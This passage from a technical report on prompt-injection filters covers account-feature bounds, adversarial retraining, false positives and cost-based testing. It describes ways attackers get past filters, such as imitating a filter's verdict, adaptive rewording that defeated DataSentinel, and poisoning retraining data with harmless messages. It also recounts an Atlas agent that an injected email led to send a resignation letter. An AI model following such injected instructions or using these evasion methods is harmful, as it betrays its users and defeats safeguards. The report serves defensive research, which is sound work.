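An operator can extend the same protection to age by adding a stability bound for it. Suppose age can move the score by at most 1 in the invented filter from earlier, which gave older accounts a discount for suspicious wording. The filter then flags messages from a three-year-old account starting at *t* = 0.40 instead of *t* = 0.92. The injection with *t* = 0.85 now scores 2.25 from that account and is flagged.

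The long-standing contributor's harmless bug report, with *t* = 0.70, fails as well. The operator can fix this by making the filter more lenient towards everyone. If the starting value in the formula changes from −1 to −3, the thresholds become:

| Filter | New account flagged from | Three-year-old account flagged from |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *t* = 0.20 | *t* = 0.92 |
| Bound of 1 on age | *t* = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | *t* = 0.40 |
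| Bound of 1, more lenient start | *t* = 0.60 | *t* = 0.80 |

The last filter passes the contributor's report and flags the injection whichever account sends it. However, it also passes a new account's message at *t* = 0.55, which both of the other filters would flag. The bound limits how far apart the thresholds can be, here to 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20, but doesn't determine where they go.

A separate bound on each account feature isn't enough, because buying or hijacking an account changes many features at once. If age, past contributions and posting frequency can each lower the score by 1, an account that looks good on all three gets a discount of 3. The gap between the best and worst accounts is then 0.60 in *t*, nearly as large as the original 0.72. The operator should instead limit the total:

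*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*) ≤ *c* if *x* and *x′* differ only in account features

Chen and colleagues define a rule of this form for features that are cheap to fake, as a stricter version of the high-confidence rule. An operator can apply it to all account features, including expensive ones, and choose a smaller limit.

The ordinary high-confidence rule would not be enough. The original invented filter already met it, because age could lower the score by at most 3.6. That is less than 3.9, so no account could get a message through if the filter was 98% sure it was malicious. But a three-year-old account could get an injection with *t* = 0.91 past the filter, which would have rated the same message about 97% likely to be malicious from a new account.

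### Features that depend on other people's accounts

A cap limits the damage from a faked feature. Another approach is to choose features that the attacker can't set alone. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that classifies an account using the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it. For example, it can use the average age of the friends' accounts, or the number of friend requests those friends have sent. It computes more than 20,000 such features, usually going up to two steps away from the account.

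If an attacker's account has 40 friends whose accounts are one year old on average, adding ten friends with five-year-old accounts raises the average to only 1.8 years. The attacker can completely change the age of their own account by buying a single old one.

Xu and colleagues leave out features of the account itself. In a spam-detection experiment, one such feature, whether the user had posted a link, came to dominate the classifier, which then flagged almost everyone who posted links. They also consider these features too easy to manipulate, and describe account age as "controlled by the account owner". Chen and colleagues, by contrast, leave age off their list of features that are easy to fake. Nobody can change an account's sign-up date, but an attacker can choose which account to use, so Xu and colleagues' description is a better fit when old accounts are for sale.

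On accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks, the new system had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a classifier using the accounts' own behaviour. At 95% precision, the new system caught half of the abusive accounts, while the older classifier never reached that precision. The new system also had a different design and was trained on millions of approximate labels in addition to the human labels used for the older one, so the connected features may not explain the whole improvement.

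Facebook estimated that the system reduced the share of abusive accounts by 27%, from 5.2% to 3.8%. Attackers had sometimes adapted to its earlier detectors within hours, but Xu and colleagues saw no sign of adaptation during a month of measurements. A month may be too short to detect adaptation by attackers who are willing to wait years for an account to age, and the evidence comes from the company that built the system.

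An attacker who controls the connected accounts can control their averages too, but this requires many more accounts. A hijacked account keeps its owner's real friends, so its connections may look normal. However, Facebook also trains the system to recognize hijacking. The system also checks accounts less often if they have spent more time active, on the theory that they are less likely to be abusive.

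To help detect prompt injection, a code-hosting site could count how many unrelated maintainers had accepted an account's work and how long those maintainers had been active. An attacker would then have to persuade several maintainers or control several established accounts. The Kai Gritun agent got work accepted by several projects within two weeks, so even this feature needs a limit. The operator of an AI assistant usually couldn't compute this feature, because the platform holds most of the records of connections between accounts.

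### When the cost estimates are wrong

Cost-aware training can backfire if faking becomes cheaper. In the example with eight accounts, the 12-month split was safe because attackers could afford only six extra months. If the price per month halves, they can afford 12, and all four attackers can cross the line. In the worst case, the robust classifier is then right about only two of the eight accounts, while the ordinary six-month split is still right about four. The robust classifier does worse because its 12-month split still misclassifies some honest accounts but no longer keeps attackers out.

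Some estimates in both of Chen's papers are out of date. The 2019 paper rates a high number of tweets as harder to fake than other posting features, partly because the 140-character limit restricted how many mentions and hashtags fit in a tweet. Twitter had already doubled that limit for most languages in 2017. The 2021 paper doesn't count similarity between tweets as easy to change, but attackers can now use a language model to reword a whole series of posts with little effort.

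Market prices make the estimates more concrete, but they change over time. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) bases the costs of Twitter bot features on estimated darknet prices for accounts. It also treats the number of followers as the attacker's gain, since a larger audience makes an account more useful to a bot operator. An injection attacker who needs one AI agent to read one comment gains little from followers, so the same price could deter one attacker and not the other. An operator should record the date and source of each estimate, and check how the classifier would perform if the price fell by half.

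### Work since 2025

Newer research extends the idea of provable limits, mostly in other fields. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) considers two ways to build a robust classifier. One uses only features that attackers can hardly change, but almost no malware feature qualifies. The other uses only features that attackers can increase but not decrease, and ensures that increasing them never lowers suspicion.

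If the second approach were applied strictly, a classifier could not treat older accounts as less suspicious, because attackers can obtain them. The monotonicity rule in Chen's 2021 paper does let age lower suspicion, relying on old accounts being expensive to get. A small cap on how much age can lower suspicion is a compromise between the two.

Checking such rules has become faster for some models. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a paper on ground movement caused by earthquakes, checks each tree in a model separately, because a sum of monotonic trees must also be monotonic. Each of the 100 trees took less than a second to check, while checking the whole model directly took 480 seconds. This method can't confirm every monotonic model, because a sum can be monotonic even if some of its trees are not.

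*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) observes that a failed check usually produces only one counterexample. An operator can't tell from one example whether the problem affects a single strange combination of features or thousands of ordinary accounts. Attackers can also use cost estimates. *CaFA* (2025) presents cost-aware attacks on neural networks that classify tabular data. The changes these attacks make satisfy the database's constraints.

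These studies cover malware, earthquakes and general tabular data. Neither they nor Chen's two papers test a prompt-injection filter. Many injection filters are neural networks, which are harder to check than small trees. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking a trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying that it resists small changes to its inputs.

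An operator could avoid checking the network by treating its output, the text score, as a single number. A small set of decision trees would combine that score with the account features, and a checking program would prove that the account features together can't lower the final score by more than the chosen limit. The proof would hold for bought, built-up and hijacked accounts because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the account. But it would not cover the text score, which an attacker could still lower by rewording the message.

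## Retraining text filters on new attacks and testing the result

An operator can make the text score harder for attackers to lower by training the filter on attacks. The simplest way is to add a fixed set of known attacks to the training data. Alternatively, a program can write new attacks against the current version of the filter throughout training, so that the filter trains on messages it has just missed. The operator can also collect attacks from real use and retrain the filter when a new kind appears.

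### Fixed sets of known attacks

Training on a fixed set of attacks can work well against similar attacks. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks web pages for AI agents. Attackers can target such a filter by adding text that imitates its output and declares the page harmless. In one test of this attack, an early version of the filter caught only 17% of injections. The researchers then trained it on 10,500 attacks aimed at the filter and 10,500 harmless samples. The finished filter caught every injection in the same test, although the test's wording had not appeared in training.

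But nobody adapted those test attacks to the finished filter. Nasr and colleagues did adapt their attacks to similar defences, which train the AI model itself on attacks prepared in advance. The reported attack success rate against one of these defences, MetaSecAlign, was 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but it was 96% under an adaptive search. Another, StruQ, failed in every case they tried.

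Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on precomputed attacks does not generalize, which researchers had already found with image classifiers. They add that optimizing new attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, but only to the range of attacks used.

### Training against an attacker who adapts

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to their detector, which checks whether a language model still repeats a secret word after reading a text. They trained this model to be easy to hijack, because a hijacked model fails to repeat the word, which reveals the injection.

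Their training method is a min-max procedure, in which a simulated attacker looks for the most damaging injections and the detector learns to catch them. In simplified notation, the detector *g* is trained to find

min over *g* of [ average of *A*(*g*) + β × average of *K*(*g*, harmless text) ]

where the attacker's best result for each injection is

*A*(*g*) = max over *x* of [ −*K*(*g*, *x*) − α × *T*(*x*) ]

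Here *x* is one version of a text containing the injection. *K* measures how far the detector is from repeating the secret word after reading a text, and *T* measures how far the AI system's answer is from the one the attacker wants. The attacker wants both to be low, so that the detector repeats the word and the system gives the attacker's answer. The detector is trained to make *K* high for injections and low for harmless text. Without the harmless-text term, it could learn never to repeat the word and so flag everything. The weights α and β set the balance, and Liu and colleagues used 1 for both.

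Suppose the attacker has three versions of an injection:

| Version | *K* | *T* | −*K* − *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague hint | 0.1 | 3.0 | −3.1 |
| Blunt command | 2.0 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Command presented as part of the job | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 |

The vague hint gets past the detector but has little effect on the AI system. The attacker chooses the third version, which has the highest total, and the detector trains on it. If training raises that version's *K* to 3, its total falls to −3.6 and the blunt command becomes the attacker's best choice, so the detector trains on the blunt command next.

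DataSentinel's training alternated between improving the attack and improving the detector for three rounds. It took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would have cost $0.90 to rent.

### How DataSentinel passed its own tests and later failed

In its designers' tests, DataSentinel flagged almost no harmless text and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. The designers also optimized new injections against it and two simpler versions. In the table, the attacker always wants the AI system to do sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. The first column of results averages six cases in which the user wants something else, such as a summary.

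| Detector | Injections missed, different user task | Injections missed, same user task |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 33% | 93% |
| Trained on simple fixed attacks | 28% | 96% |
| Trained by the min-max procedure | 2% | 87% |

Training on fixed attacks barely helped, while the min-max procedure stopped nearly all the attacks in the first column. The last column shows a limit of any detector that looks for instructions. If the user already wants sentiment analysis, the attacker can change the answer by adding misleading material that contains no instruction.

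Liu and colleagues reported that DataSentinel missed only 1% of injections when the user wanted spam detection and the attacker wanted sentiment analysis. Nasr and colleagues later bypassed DataSentinel in every case using the same two tasks, making the AI system do one when the user had asked for the other. The AI system did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

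One successful message described spam detection as the main job and sentiment as a clue to the answer, without telling the system to abandon the user's task. DataSentinel was trained on very different attacks. To save time, its training let the simulated attacker change only a short string between the harmless text and the injection, and the same string had to work for every example. The final string was gibberish, and every training injection asked for a short summary.

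Liu and colleagues argue that this restriction did little harm, because the detector also withstood attacks that changed the whole text. However, those attacks used the same gradient method as the training. DataSentinel's failure is therefore compatible with Nasr and colleagues' qualification, since the attack that defeated it was probably outside the range it had trained on. The failure shows how narrow the protection from min-max training can be, but it doesn't show that such training is useless.

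### Making the training attacks more varied

A language model can write more natural training attacks than a gradient method. *SecPO* (2026) uses one to reword injections, tries each version on the model being trained, and has another language model score the results. The best versions go into the next round of rewording, and the model trains on the final ones. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a fairly small model. SecPO trains the AI model itself, so training a small filter might take less computing time.

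More computing power doesn't guarantee more varied attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by trial and error ended up using just two templates. A model can learn to resist those two and remain vulnerable to other attacks. The paper concludes that training attacks need to cover different strategies as well as succeed.

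Cao and colleagues tried to get this variety by attacking many websites. Their attacking model keeps a record of what has worked and failed on each site, and has access to the filter's reasoning. It gets up to five attempts per example and stops after ten successes on a site. A separate model discards attacks that are unrealistic or no longer harmful. They train the filter on the successful attacks.

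The researchers tested two sizes of filter on websites kept out of training. With five attempts per example, almost none of the attacks succeeded. With ten attempts, the attacker beat the two filters on 3.12% and 5.62% of examples. These are the researchers' own figures, and the attacker used the method the filters had trained against.

Ten attempts is also a low limit. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of four filters, which used different tasks, most of the successful searches needed more than ten.

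A second test is more encouraging because it used an outside attack program, PIArena, on tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against each of Cao and colleagues' filters, compared with 46% against DataSentinel and 92% against PromptGuard. However, the comparison lists only attack success rates, so a filter that flagged every text, including harmless ones, would score 0%.

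The false positive rate was about 0.25% in ordinary web browsing. Accuracy figures imply higher rates, about 0.9% and 1.3%, on the researchers' main test set, where harmless pages could contain inserted messages that resembled the attacks in form. These rates are still low, but an operator whose users receive many instructions and notices should expect them rather than 0.25%.

### Continuous retraining at OpenAI

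*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, rewarding the model when an injection worked. Before choosing its final attack, the model can test drafts in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

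In one case, the attacking model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, and had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also uses the results to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

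OpenAI says it can also use the same programme to respond to attacks seen in real use, by imitating outside attackers' methods and including them in training. This could protect against new versions of an attack as well as exact copies, but the first victims may already have been harmed.

OpenAI doesn't report attack success rates before or after retraining, or the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much the programme helps. The programme also trains the agent, not a separate filter. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

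Attackers can repeat their search after each update to a filter. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites injections to suit the defence, makes this point about detectors trained on its own attacks. The training is worthwhile, but the benchmark can start again with the injections that still get through. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, such as the address for an email, rather than looking for malicious text.

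### Harmless messages that contain suspicious words

Training on attacks can also teach a filter to react to particular words. Many injections tell an AI system to ignore something, so a filter may learn to flag the word "ignore" wherever it appears. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), the paper that introduced the filter now called PIGuard, reports that Protect AI's filter flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning.

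The NotInject test measures how often filters flag harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. The words were chosen by comparing how often they appeared in attacks and in harmless prompts, and people then reviewed the most suspicious ones. A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each using one, two or three of the words. Four open-source filters each flagged at least 40% of these sentences.

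To reduce the problem in their own filter, Li and Liu ran it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single word is an attack, so any word the filter flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of the flagged words, and added the texts to the training data. The resulting filter had an average accuracy of more than 83% across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject.

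Li and Liu wrote the new training texts with the same language model they used for NotInject and a similar method, which probably helped the filter on that test, although they didn't train on NotInject itself. PIGuard still disrupted much of the agents' ordinary work in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, so a filter evidently needs to do more than handle suspicious words in short sentences to be usable in an office.

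A small test can miss the problem completely. Munirathinam added a detector that looks for reworded versions of known attacks. It caused no new false positives among 56 harmless prompts in one dataset, but raised the number from 3 to 13 on NotInject. A filter that flags none of 56 harmless messages could plausibly still have a false positive rate as high as 5%.

The min-max procedure does not prevent false positives by itself, either. Liu and colleagues also used it to train an ordinary classifier, which flagged between 30% and 72% of harmless texts, depending on the task. Their training texts all came from one collection of news, so the classifier may have flagged other kinds of text because they differed from its training data.

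### Polluted feedback

Operators can reduce false positives by retraining on messages that reviewers have marked as safe, but attackers can exploit this. An attacker could send many harmless messages that share an unusual phrase, wait for reviewers to clear them, and use the phrase in an injection after the filter is retrained. The reviewers would have made no mistakes, because the messages they cleared were harmless.

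Suppose a phrase appears in 10 of 1,000 injections and 10 of 10,000 harmless messages in the training data. It is ten times as common in injections, so its presence multiplies the odds of an attack by 10. An attacker then adds 190 harmless messages containing the phrase to the data. The phrase now appears in 200 of 10,190 harmless messages, or about 2%, compared with 1% of injections. A filter that learned from these frequencies would treat the phrase as a sign of safety and halve the odds.

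Account data can help here even if the filter doesn't use them to judge messages. If the operator accepts at most five training messages from each account, the attacker needs 38 accounts to supply 190. At the earlier estimate of $1.24 per verified account, those accounts would cost about $47, so the limit is useful but weak. A limit on the number of training messages that share an unusual phrase would be harder to get around by opening more accounts.

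An operator could also adapt Li and Liu's vocabulary check to look for the opposite bias by adding common phrases to known injections and checking whether any phrase sharply lowers the score. If one did, the operator could investigate where that phrase came from before releasing the retrained filter. These safeguards are proposals, and this example is hypothetical.

The same harmless messages can also build up the attacker's account record. A filter that uses both text and account features could then become more lenient towards both the phrase and the account, and testing only one kind of feature would not reveal the combined effect.

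### Testing text and account features together

The procedure below is a proposed test of a filter that uses both kinds of feature. Researchers have already used most of its parts separately, though often outside prompt injection.

| Part of the test | Existing example | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Keep later dates and whole accounts out of training | Niverthi and colleagues tested on later cases of ban evasion and removed overlapping comparison accounts | Doing both for an injection filter |
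| Set the false positive rate before the attack | Wen and colleagues set two injection filters to 5% | Also checking the rate for new accounts |
| Let the attacker change several kinds of input | Akhtar and colleagues changed bots' account data, post data and timing | Including the message's wording and the account's age and record |
| Measure the cost of success | Feng and colleagues counted queries, dollars and accounts for attacks on image classifiers | Measuring money, time and queries for injections |

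The operator first splits the data by both account and date, with each account feature as it stood when the message arrived.

Next, the operator chooses a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%, on a separate set of harmless messages. The set should include some messages with suspicious words, like those in NotInject. The false positive rate can be higher for new accounts than it is overall. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 harmless messages come from new accounts, and 80 of the filter's 100 false positives are among them, the rate is 1% overall but 8% for new accounts.

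The attacker then gets a budget for each target, say $50, 30 days and 500 queries, and a price list for accounts. For each type of account, a program or a person searches for wording that passes the filter and makes the AI system do what the attacker wants. The invented figures below show why the search should cover account type and wording together. In them, each query costs 5 cents and an account can send 50 a day.

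| Account | Price | Queries needed | Total cost | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $1 | 400 | $21.00 | 8 |
| One year old | $8 | 100 | $13.00 | 2 |
| Three years old | $20 | 10 | $20.50 | 1 |

The cheapest attack costs $13 and combines a moderately old account with some rewording. A test that changed only the wording, using a new account, would give a cost of $21, and a test that relied on the oldest account would give $20.50. Either test would overstate the cost of beating the filter by more than 50%.

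Hijacked accounts need a separate test because they have no reliable price. The operator can give the test attacker an established account for free, then measure how much rewording and how many queries an attack still needs. If attacks are almost as easy as with no filter, good account features are outweighing suspicious text.

The operator should repeat the whole test with a text-only filter set to the same false positive rate. Otherwise, an improvement might come from a stricter threshold instead of the account features. After any retraining, the attacker should search again for attacks that get past the filter, since testing on old attacks measures only whether the filter has learned to catch those messages.

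Testers should report the share of targets on which the attack succeeded within several budgets, such as $10, $20 and $50, along with the days and queries used and where the search stopped. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence is robust. A filter that withstands a $50 search may still fail against someone willing to spend $500.
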